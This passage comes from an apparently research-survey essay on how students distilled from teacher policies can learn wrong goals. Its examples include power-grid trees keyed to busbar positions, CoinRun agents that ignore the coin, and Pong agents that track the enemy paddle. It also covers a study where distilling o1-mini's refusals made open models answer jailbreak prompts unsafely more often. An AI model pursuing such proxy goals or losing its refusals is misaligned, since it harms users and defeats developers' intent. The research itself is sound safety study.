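This can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose three inputs always have the same value, and a model outputs their majority value. Shuffling any one of them changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority. All three therefore have an importance of zero, although the model depends on them completely. Line loadings and busbar positions are correlated because switching redirects the current. Shuffling can also create impossible states, such as a heavily loaded line in an arrangement that would leave it with almost no current.

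The finding is better supported for the tree than for the teacher, because anyone can read which inputs the tree uses. The tree first tests the busbar of element 8 and tests other quantities, such as demand, only at deeper levels. The only evidence for the teacher is permutation importance.

Several biases could have caused the substitution. Busbar positions are discrete, which suits a tree's thresholds. The training data may also have contributed, because every state in it contained a heavily loaded line. The students therefore never had to learn to tell calm states from stressed ones, for which loading is the obvious cue. Busbar positions also record the teacher's earlier actions. If the teacher tends to follow one action with another, a student can predict the second from the busbar positions without learning what prompted the first. Busbar positions would then be a shortcut that becomes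 less reliable once the student's own actions set the switches.

The substitution is also a problem for anyone who uses a distilled tree to explain its teacher. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distill an agent into a tree and use a language model to turn the tree's tests into an explanation of the agent's action. With the grid controller, such an explanation could cite element 8 when the teacher was responding to line 11.

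### Why the students outlasted their teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds offer three explanations. The teacher had not finished learning and sometimes chose poor actions at random, whereas the students always gave the same action in the same state. The distillation data concentrated on stressed states, where decisions matter. And trees make good use of busbar positions, which may be a simpler guide to switching than line loadings.

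The first explanation is plausible and could easily be tested by making the teacher always take its most probable action, but the study reports no such test. A student trained on all states would test the second explanation, and a neural student trained on the same data would test the third, but the study includes neither. The tree's inductive bias may therefore have had little to do with the improvement.

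A student can outperform a deterministic teacher. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) used a deterministic expert that simulates every action one step ahead and takes the one with the lowest maximum loading. On a larger grid, the expert scored 37.9 on a benchmark where doing nothing scores 0. A neural student trained on the expert's chosen actions scored 38.3, while one trained on soft labels scored 43.8. The soft labels gave each action a probability proportional to exp((1 − ρ)/0.01), where ρ is the maximum loading after the action. If the only two options lead to maximum loadings of 0.85 and 0.86, they get probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the student learns that both work. Hassouna and colleagues argue that soft labels favour actions that work in many situations over actions that are only marginally best in one.

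De Jong and colleagues suggest something similar for their own students, which chose rare actions less often than their experts did. An action that is often best is probably robust, and a rare one may be too specialized. The 100-leaf tree, which mostly uses two actions, would be an extreme case of this.

The tree's longer survival doesn't mean it was safer in every respect. In one of three scenarios that Dmitruka and Freivalds plotted, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. Hassouna and colleagues explain that the simulator disconnects a line only when its loading stays above 1 for three consecutive steps. Counting survived weeks therefore misses shorter overloads. One spike doesn't show that the tree generally overloads lines more than its teacher, and comparing their total time above the limit over all 100 episodes would be more informative.

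### A grid with a line missing

Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on busbar positions may generalize poorly when the same positions occur under different electrical conditions, but they did not test their students on a changed grid. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) ran the closest available test in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*. They trained neural students on decisions from experts that simulate each action, using a similar 14-substation grid that was either intact or had one of six lines out of service. They then tested the students with one of two other lines disabled. Accuracy here means how often the student chose the expert's action.

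| Controller | Accuracy, familiar grids | Accuracy, new outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, new outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | | | 81.8% | 86.3% |
| Fully connected network | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Graph network | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Graph network trained on the new outages | | 80.7% | | 92.7% |

The new outages were easier to handle, since even a controller that did nothing completed more days. The fully connected network still did worse, falling from 4.5 points above the greedy expert to 2.6 below. The graph network did better because its architecture passes information along the grid's connections and reuses the same weights everywhere, so removing a line removes a path instead of creating an unfamiliar pattern across the whole input.

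The fully connected network's accuracy fell by 42 points, but the share of days it completed fell by only 2.6 points. De Jong and colleagues explain that several actions often work equally well, so the network can disagree with the expert and still complete the day. They add that many of the wrong predictions may come from a few difficult days.

No one has run this test on the tree. If the tree kept applying action 147 after an outage made the action harmful, one could say it was pursuing the goal "keep substation 8 arranged this way" instead of "relieve overloaded lines". But it might be unable to recognize the change, which would be a failure of ability. The teacher is also a poor stand-in for an aligned one, since it failed to last three weeks in 63 of 100 episodes on the grid where it trained.

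### How a student's mistakes accumulate

Even if the grid is unchanged, one wrong switching action by the student can put it in a state that the teacher never visited, where the student is more likely to make further mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the quadratic worst case in terms of total cost. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher with probability ε per step in the states that the teacher visits, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. The student's total cost J then satisfies

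J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T remaining steps. The bound is tight, meaning that quadratic growth does occur on some tasks.

If ε is instead the error rate in the states that the student itself visits, and one wrong action followed by perfect control adds at most u to the total cost, the bound becomes linear in T:

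J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

If the teacher could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small, but when a mistake can cause a blackout, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

Suppose a student agrees with its teacher on 99% of steps. Over a three-week episode it disagrees about 60 times, with an even chance of a disagreement in the first six hours. The quadratic bound limits the extra cost to 365,783, which is uninformative because an episode can cost at most 6,048. If every mistake could be repaired at a cost of at most 5, and the student also agreed with its teacher on 99% of steps in the states it reaches itself, the linear bound would limit the extra cost to about 302. The actual outcome depends on how many disagreements are fatal. The next table assumes that disagreements occur independently.

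| Share of disagreements that cause a blackout | Chance of lasting three weeks at 99% agreement |
|---|---|
| All | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% |

By contrast, the distilled tree disagreed with its teacher on more than a fifth of the test states and still lasted longer, so most of its disagreements must have been harmless or even helpful.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, for a deterministic teacher, training on fixed examples can keep the student's performance shortfall relative to the teacher linear rather than quadratic in the episode's length. This requires a logarithmic loss and a student that uses the same policy at every step and could represent the teacher exactly. A tree with 100 leaves almost certainly cannot represent a neural network exactly. For such cases, *Computational-Statistical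 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that any method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses can have an error that exceeds the best possible student's by a factor that grows with the episode's length. The paper lists distillation from a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one source of this mismatch.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to train the student on the states that it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

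1. Run the teacher, record the states it visits and its action in each, and train a first student on these examples.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Have the teacher label those states with the actions it would have taken.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that performs best in validation.

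In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a student that learned only from a human's driving did not improve with more data, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student trained without DAgger often stayed stuck if it ended up right against one. DAgger students eventually learned to get free, because the teacher had labelled those situations too.

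Dmitruka and Freivalds did not use DAgger, so their tree learned only from states that the teacher had reached. De Jong and colleagues recommended DAgger for grid control in both of their papers. It is an early form of on-policy distillation, which developers now also use for language models. DAgger alone would not prepare a student for a missing power line that never comes up in training.

### VIPER and later tree policies

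Ordinary DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad, which wastes leaves when the student is a small tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows that agreement can be a very poor guide to reward. In its example, the teacher walks left along a corridor and, just before the end, turns down to collect a reward of 300. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher on 99 of 100 steps but misses the turn and gets nothing. One that always walks right agrees on only one step but collects a reward of just under 300 at the other end.

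Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight that reflects how much is at stake there:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the teacher, and V(s) is the total future reward if it follows the teacher from state s onward. The weight is 1 if the worst action would reduce the future reward from 100 to 99, and 100 if that action would reduce it to 0. VIPER runs DAgger but draws the training examples for each tree in proportion to these weights. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, compared with 7,967 for ordinary DAgger.

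The weights depend only on the teacher's reward. If breaking a safety rule barely changes that reward, as with a brief overload that causes no blackout, the states where the rule applies get little weight, and a small tree may leave the rule out. A developer with an aligned teacher would have to give these states extra weight.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, object that DAgger adds states the teacher may never encounter, which changes the tree's structure. Their method uses only states the teacher visits but scores every possible action by its long-term consequences, so the tree also learns which wrong actions are worst. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the extracted policy will perform poorly if no tree approximates the teacher well, a problem that better weighting cannot solve.

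In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (October 2026), Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson added information that the teacher did not have. Their teacher was a language model that helped a simulated warehouse robot when it got stuck, for example by planning a new route or telling it to wait. Answers the model gave repeatedly became rules in a tree. After each episode, the researchers replayed it without each intervention to see whether that intervention had been necessary. In all three runs, this process removed the rule to wait for every pedestrian. On 20 new layouts, the finished tree handled 18.3 correctly on average, while the language model alone handled 16.3. The tree also responded much faster, which may explain part of the difference.

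Another advantage of small trees is that software can sometimes prove how they will behave. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests, as its neural teacher had. But a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, though the teacher did not fail from there. After the researchers added one corrective rule, the program proved within seconds that the tree would never lose. Such a proof requires an exact model of the environment and holds only for that model, so a proof for an intact power grid would not cover a grid with a line missing.

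## Game-playing agents: Pong and CoinRun

Researchers can tell a wrong goal from a missing ability more easily in a video game than on a power grid, because they can move the object that the agent should reach, leave every obstacle in place, and watch where the agent goes.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training, but in a random accessible place during testing. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

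To find out how much variation would prevent this, the researchers trained more agents, randomizing the coin's position in a different share of training levels for each. They counted it as an ability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and as a goal failure if it reached the end of the level without the coin. Randomizing the coin's position in only 2% of training levels made goal failures much rarer, and larger shares reduced them further.

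An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, which suggests that the coin influenced them slightly.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of almost 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as in the original. Even with the larger pool, their agent also ran to the end of the level. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident. When they let the coin's position vary within the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

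Other tasks may need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

### What the agents had learned instead

"Reach the end of the level" could mean running right or running to the wall. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish these because their agents had an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An actor that also had the goal of reaching the wall would stop there, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept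 going right all 114 times it got there.

The actor and critic learned from the same correct rewards and shared most of their network, yet they generalized differently. The critic's role resembles that of a teacher, so in this case a learner ended up with a different goal from the model that guided it. But the critic's goal was also wrong, so the result is not direct evidence about aligned teachers.

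Another experiment shows why training by reward may favour proxies. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the agent finds keys more often than it opens chests, which makes finding keys easier to learn from. This explanation applies less to distillation, where the teacher labels every step.

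Langosco and colleagues also tried out their formal test for goal-directed behaviour, on paths through a small grid. They compared how probable each path τ would be under two mixtures:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

R is a possible goal, d is a fixed rule that maps what lies ahead to an action, and η is the weight given to each in advance. A lower negative logarithm means a more probable path.

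| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the target's old position | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| At random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test classified the path to the old position as goal-directed and the random wandering as a failure of ability. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

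### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled enemy follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can exploit this by watching the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. They measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball while a random player was in control. Later work reports a correlation of 99.9%.

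They used a concept bottleneck to discover the problem. A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its decisions on quantities people can understand. Their system first lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to play from these quantities, and VIPER distills it into a decision tree. In one Pong position, the tree chose its action based on the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

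This was not apparent from ordinary scores. The trees averaged 17.2 points and conventional neural agents that learned from the screen image averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human player. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for a good player. But when the researchers made the enemy invisible while it went on playing, both kinds of agent did about as badly as a random player.

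The version of Pong in which the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball can test whether the agents had a wrong goal. An agent whose goal is to line up with the enemy can still do so, and will miss the ball. Recording how closely the agent's paddle stays level with the motionless one would show whether the agent is following the enemy. Making the enemy invisible does not show whether the goal was wrong, because it leaves the agents nothing to follow.

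The agents' error can be described in two ways. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) describes the agents as using the enemy's height to estimate the ball's. On this view, an agent's behaviour fits the goal of returning the ball, but it has a bad way of locating the ball. Judging by behaviour alone, its goal could equally be to line up with the enemy. Both descriptions predict the same play, so these scores cannot show which is right.

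### A program with one bad test

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) made the error easier to find and repair. Its method distills a neural agent into a small tree, then writes the tree as a short Python program. Each test in the tree can use one quantity or the difference between two, such as the distance from the player's paddle to the ball. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their neural teachers on six of eight Atari games.

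One of the Pong programs has six tests, and only one of them uses the enemy's height. The program reaches that test when the ball is in the part of the screen farther from the player. Its most important quantity is the distance between the player's paddle and the ball, so the program isn't simply following the enemy. That one test still causes trouble when the enemy stands still, because the program then chooses a direction from an out-of-date position.

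Kohler and colleagues repaired the program by making that test use the ball's height instead of the enemy's. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the enemy stopped moving. Delfosse and colleagues had instead removed the enemy from the list of objects and retrained their agent. That also worked, and the new agent could play against an invisible enemy.

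The edit also helps us judge whether the program was already capable of the intended task, which goal misgeneralization requires. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a model as capable if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well, for example with a little extra training. Changing one name in a program is a very quick form of tuning. A neural network can't be edited this simply, so it is harder to tell whether a network that follows the enemy could also follow the ball.

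### Inheriting a wrong goal or acquiring one

A student can inherit a wrong goal from its teacher, or it can learn one from a teacher whose goal is right. The Pong results mainly concern the first case. Neural agents trained directly on the game also failed when the enemy disappeared, so a tree distilled from such an agent could have copied the fault.

Kohler and colleagues give a clearer example of inheritance in Seaquest, a submarine game in which players are supposed to rescue divers, according to the manual. The game rewards killing enemies but gives nothing for picking up a diver, and neither the neural teacher nor the program distilled from it brought divers back to the surface. Adding a rule that made the submarine rise once it had a diver raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. The fault originated in the reward, so this is goal misspecification passed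 from teacher to student.

It is less clear whether the enemy test in the Pong program came from the program or its teacher. The ball's height and the enemy's are so similar that a tree learner would score them almost equally as tests. A tiny chance difference in the data could lead it to choose the enemy's height even if the teacher followed the ball. Running the program and its teacher on the same frames with a motionless enemy would show which of them introduced the error.

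Dillies and colleagues found a similar error in a case where the data was correct. They recorded about 8,000 steps of Pong and used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data, to recover the rules that govern how the game's objects move. The enemy moves up or down depending on whether the ball is above or below it. Because of its simplicity bias, the search instead returned a shorter formula in which the enemy has the same vertical speed as the ball, which is true in the vast majority of steps. The formula only predicts the game and has no goal, but a student of an aligned player could go wrong in the same way.

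### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an aligned teacher always moves its paddle towards the ball's height, even if the enemy stands still. The student is a decision tree with at most ten leaves, each of which must contain at least 1% of the training frames. Each test in the tree can use only one of three inputs: the ball's height, the height of the student's own paddle, and the height difference between the two paddles. The rule "move towards the enemy's height" matches the teacher's action in 998 of 1,000 frames. All these numbers are invented.

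The tree can express the paddle rule with a single test, which asks whether the difference between the paddles is positive. The ball rule is harder, because it compares two separate inputs. Its boundary between "up" and "down" is therefore diagonal, and as with the rotated tables, a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. If the two heights are independent and spread evenly over the screen, the best staircase with L leaves disagrees with the teacher on a share of frames equal to

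1/(2L)

With ten leaves that is 5%, so the tree matches the teacher in 950 of 1,000 frames. It would need 250 leaves to reach 998. (In a real game the player's paddle tends to stay near the ball's height, where the staircase makes most of its mistakes, so it would do even worse.)

The paddle rule therefore gives the small tree higher fidelity than the ball rule, so a learner that maximizes fidelity will choose it. The remaining leaves cannot correct the two wrong frames, because those frames would have to be the majority in a leaf to change its answer, and a leaf must hold at least ten frames in every 1,000.

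We now assume that the enemy stops after each return, at a height unrelated to the ball's, and that the ball is travelling towards the player in half of all frames. In that half, the paddle rule still gives the right direction two thirds of the time, because the ball and the enemy are often both above or both below the player's paddle.

| Frames | Tree that follows the paddle | Best ten-leaf tree that follows the ball |
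|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Enemy stops after each return, all frames | 83.2% | 95.0% |
| Enemy stops after each return, ball approaching | 66.7% | 95.0% |

The figures measure agreement with the teacher. A test on ordinary frames would rank the wrong student first. Even if 1% of the test frames came from games in which the enemy stops, that student's average agreement would still be 99.6%. DAgger would not reveal the problem either, as long as the enemy kept moving in the games the student played.

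Here the size limit, the single-input tests and the choice of inputs together caused the error. If the developer also supplied the height difference between the ball and the player's paddle, one test would copy the teacher perfectly. Kohler and colleagues found such differences essential on the Atari games, where trees whose tests each used only one quantity never came close to their teachers, even with many nodes.

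Whether the student has a wrong goal depends partly on how one defines ability. The student is competent at moving to the enemy's height. A tree of the same size could follow the ball in 95% of frames, but the student would need entirely new tests to do so, and it is debatable whether growing a new tree counts as quick tuning.

### Distilling players of generated games

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Researchers use Procgen to test whether agents can handle unseen levels. At least two studies have distilled agents on Procgen and examined how well the students generalized.

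In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) trained 50 experts on CoinRun, each on a single level, and distilled them into one student. An expert can master its level by memorizing the background, so most did poorly on other levels. The student did about as well as the experts across all 50 levels. It also completed more than half of 100 new levels, largely by running right and jumping as soon as possible. Most of its failures came from enemies in its path.

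A simpler experiment suggests how combining teachers helps. Guillet and colleagues trained experts to balance a pendulum using 30 inputs. Only three described the pendulum directly, and ten others were mixtures of those three, combined differently from level to level. The experts relied on both the true inputs and the mixtures. A student taught by 12 experts relied almost entirely on the three true inputs, and the effect appeared with as few as four experts. A mixture that helped predict one expert's actions was misleading for the others, so the student learned to ignore it.

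Learning from several experts protects a student only against cues that differ between them. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, so adding experts would not make running right a less reliable strategy. That strategy fits the goal "reach the end of the level" as well as "get the coin". We also don't know whether the experts sought the coin, since each may just have learned a route.

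Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a student can generalize better than its teacher. Many agents learn to estimate future reward by temporal difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. For a simple table of estimates, Lyle and colleagues divide the error into patterns. The part that belongs to pattern i shrinks as

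error(t) = error(0) · exp(−t · (1 − γλᵢ))

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The number λᵢ is 1 if the pattern is the same in every state and −1 if it reverses at every step. With γ = 0.99, the reversing pattern disappears 199 times as fast as the constant one (1.99/0.01). This is the opposite order from spectral bias. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained this way must fit jagged targets early on, and so learns to treat similar states separately.

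A student avoids this problem because it copies a trained policy that no longer changes. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten levels of each game and distilled each agent into a new network, using the KL divergence on states the teacher had visited. The students did clearly better than their teachers on new levels of BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. In the other games the improvement was smaller or absent.

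Neither study moved the goal in its test levels, which had new layouts but followed the same rules as the training levels. A CoinRun student could therefore get a perfect score without ever responding to the coin. Better generalization of this kind could even make a wrong goal more harmful, because a student that is better at dodging enemies will also reach the wrong place more often.

### Distilling a coin-seeking teacher

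None of these studies distills a coin-seeking teacher on levels where the coin is always at the end. That experiment would test directly whether a student can acquire a wrong goal from an aligned teacher, and most of its parts already exist:

1. Train a teacher on levels with the coin in random places, and check that it collects the coin wherever it lies.
2. Run the teacher on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and record its action probabilities.
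3. Train students on these records alone. Some should have the teacher's architecture and others a smaller or different one, and some should start from the teacher's initial weights.
4. Measure each student's fidelity to the teacher on new levels with the coin at the end.
5. Test teacher and students on levels with random coins, counting separately how often each gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or dies or gets stuck.

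Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. A student of the same design, distilled on levels with randomly placed coins, would show whether that design can learn to seek the coin. Making the coin invisible during testing would show how often students reach it by accident. Another group of students should learn on the same levels from a teacher that only runs right. If both groups behaved alike when the coin moved, the first group had learned nothing useful about the coin-seeking teacher's goal from its labels.

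The labels might convey very little about the teacher's goal. On these levels, a coin-seeking teacher has little reason to do anything but go right until it sees the coin, which is next to the wall. Soft labels could still contain traces of the goal, for example if the teacher becomes more certain of its action when it sees the coin. Students that start from the teacher's initial weights might also pick up its goal without clear evidence in the labels, much as the digit classifiers learned from noise. Other students seem more likely to learn to run right, because the agents trained by reward learned this from similar levels and the wading-bird students learned to read digits despite having good teachers.

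If a student closely matched the teacher on familiar levels, but on unfamiliar ones avoided every enemy and ran past coins that the teacher collected, it would meet all three conditions for taking a wrong goal from an aligned teacher. Researchers could then add random-coin levels to the distillation data, starting at 2%, to see whether a student needs as little variation as an agent trained by reward. The experiment would not need much compute, since each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on one GPU.

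## Safe refusals copied from one language model into others

The coin experiment is still only a proposal, but researchers have already tried to distill a language model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained open models from other developers on answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. They hoped to make these student models safer in languages other than English, which safety training usually covers less well. Most of the students gave unsafe answers more often than before.

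### Copying o1-mini's answers

The training prompts came from XSafety, a collection of 28,190 prompts in ten languages that test whether a model gives harmful answers. o1-mini answered each prompt, and its answers served as hard labels because OpenAI does not reveal the token probabilities that soft labels require. The three main students were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, whose names end in their size in billions of parameters. Their developers had already trained all three to refuse harmful requests, so the study tests whether distillation can improve existing refusals.

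Zhang and colleagues left the students' original weights fixed and trained small adapters, a method known as LoRA. To each weight matrix W₀ it adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000 at the study's inner dimension of 16. The adapters made up about 0.5% of each student's parameters.

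The test used a different collection, MultiJail, with 315 prompts in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). In a sample of 300 answers, it labeled 150 unsafe and human graders labeled 136, so it was slightly stricter than they were. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Average of repeated runs |
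|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2% | 11.6% | |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.8% | 11.6% | |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | |

The increases in unsafe answers for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B held up across five runs each, but the increase for Llama-3-8B did not. Three of Llama's four runs ended below the original 12.5%, and the four average 12.4% (the paper reports 12.73%, which does not match the runs it lists). Its share of safe answers did fall, from 77.3% to an average of 73.4%, as more answers became invalid. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of an adapter gave nearly the same result, with 19.8% unsafe answers.

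### Results by language

The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, German, Japanese, Arabic, Russian, Bengali and Hindi. Zhang and colleagues single out Swahili and Javanese as test languages that were absent from training, but according to their table, Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai were absent too. Only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali were in both the training and test sets.

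The test languages are grouped by how much text exists in each. Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate rose by 14.0 points in the group with the most text, 18.6 in the middle group and 18.1 in the group with the least. Every group mixes familiar and unfamiliar languages, so these figures cannot show whether the model did worse in unfamiliar ones.

Of the other two students, Llama-3-8B had an unsafe rate that rose by an average of 0.2 points across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese in the main run. Because the rate fell by 2 to 3 points in both Swahili and Javanese, it must have risen by about 5 to 7 points in Bengali, even though the training data included Bengali. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern in another group of languages. Its unsafe rate fell by 2 points in Arabic, which was in its training data, and must have risen by nearly 4 points on average in Korean and Thai, which were not. Including a language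 in the distillation data therefore did not reliably protect a student in that language.

Some of the change reflects an improved ability to write valid answers. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were invalid. After distillation, invalid answers fell by about 10% and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. The original model had seemed safe in Swahili partly because it could hardly write a coherent answer. Llama-3-8B's invalid answers in Javanese fell by half, but safe answers made up most of the difference.

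### Borderline answers and forgetting

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes, which may combine. First, many of the teacher's answers were long, careful responses that discussed a sensitive subject and stopped just short of being unsafe, rather than plain refusals. Second, a student may amplify the teacher's own occasional failures. The third cause, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. They cite the students' lower scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, as evidence of forgetting.

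To test the first cause, the researchers had another model, Gemma-3-12B, sort the teacher's answers. It labeled 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as borderline and 9.7% as neither. They then trained new students on only the simple refusals.

| Student | Measure | Before | All teacher answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe answers | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | Arithmetic problems solved | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
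| Gemma-2-2B | Unsafe answers | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| | Arithmetic problems solved | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| | Arithmetic problems solved | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B became safer than they had been before distillation, and Gemma-2-2B's increase shrank by more than half, so the content of the labels clearly mattered. Arithmetic hardly recovered, so something other than the borderline answers had harmed it. Lost arithmetic is also poor evidence of lost refusals, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B got worse at arithmetic but better at refusing.

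However, the test does not isolate the effect of the borderline answers. The filter also removed the "neither" class, which includes cases where the teacher complied with a harmful request. The improvement could therefore come partly from removing the teacher's mistakes, which is the second proposed cause. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure how often the new students refuse harmless requests. A model trained only on short refusals might refuse too much, although its arithmetic scores show that it does not refuse everything.

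Borderline answers could mislead a student if only a few of their tokens determine what the teacher withholds. Suppose a 300-token answer has ten such tokens. Hard labels give every token equal weight, so about 97% of the training signal would teach the student to write at length about a dangerous subject.

### How much is due to the student?

Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in architecture plausibly explain why the Gemma models became so much less safe. The results for their larger students do not fit this explanation well. Llama-2-13B's unsafe rate rose by 8.4 points, more than Gemma-3-12B's 6.8, while Llama-3-8B's barely changed. All six students are Transformers, and they differ in size, pretraining text, earlier safety training and design details, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of architecture.

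*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used the same Gemma-2-2B student, with the larger Gemma-2-9B as its teacher and harmless instructions as training data. The share of harmful requests that the student fulfilled on the SORRY-Bench benchmark rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. Ordinary training on the same data without a teacher raised it to 53.2%. Gemma-2-2B's refusals can therefore fall sharply even without a teacher from another family, safety-related data or distillation.

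The result also depended on the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. The student's rate was only 19.2% when neither model used the template during distillation, 18.3% when only the student used it, and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The collapse occurred only when both used it, which suggests an interaction, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template causes most of the damage. The tests themselves all used the template, as a released product would.

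These results suggest that the relevant inductive bias is the student's initial weights. The student learned to refuse during its developer's safety training, but further training can easily disrupt those refusals, and how easily depends on the model and the format of the data. The initial weights determine how much of the student's earlier behaviour survives, rather than favouring a particular wrong rule as a preference for simple cues does.

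The students of o1-mini are therefore a weak example of learning a wrong goal from an aligned teacher. The teacher was mostly safe on the test prompts, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely the students matched it on XSafety prompts or how often they answered those prompts unsafely, so it is unclear whether the failure is specific to new inputs. The results are better described as weakened refusals, because no student consistently pursued another goal, such as helping with every request. Gemma-2-2B still avoided unsafe answers on nearly four fifths of the test prompts.

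### Traits that do cross between families

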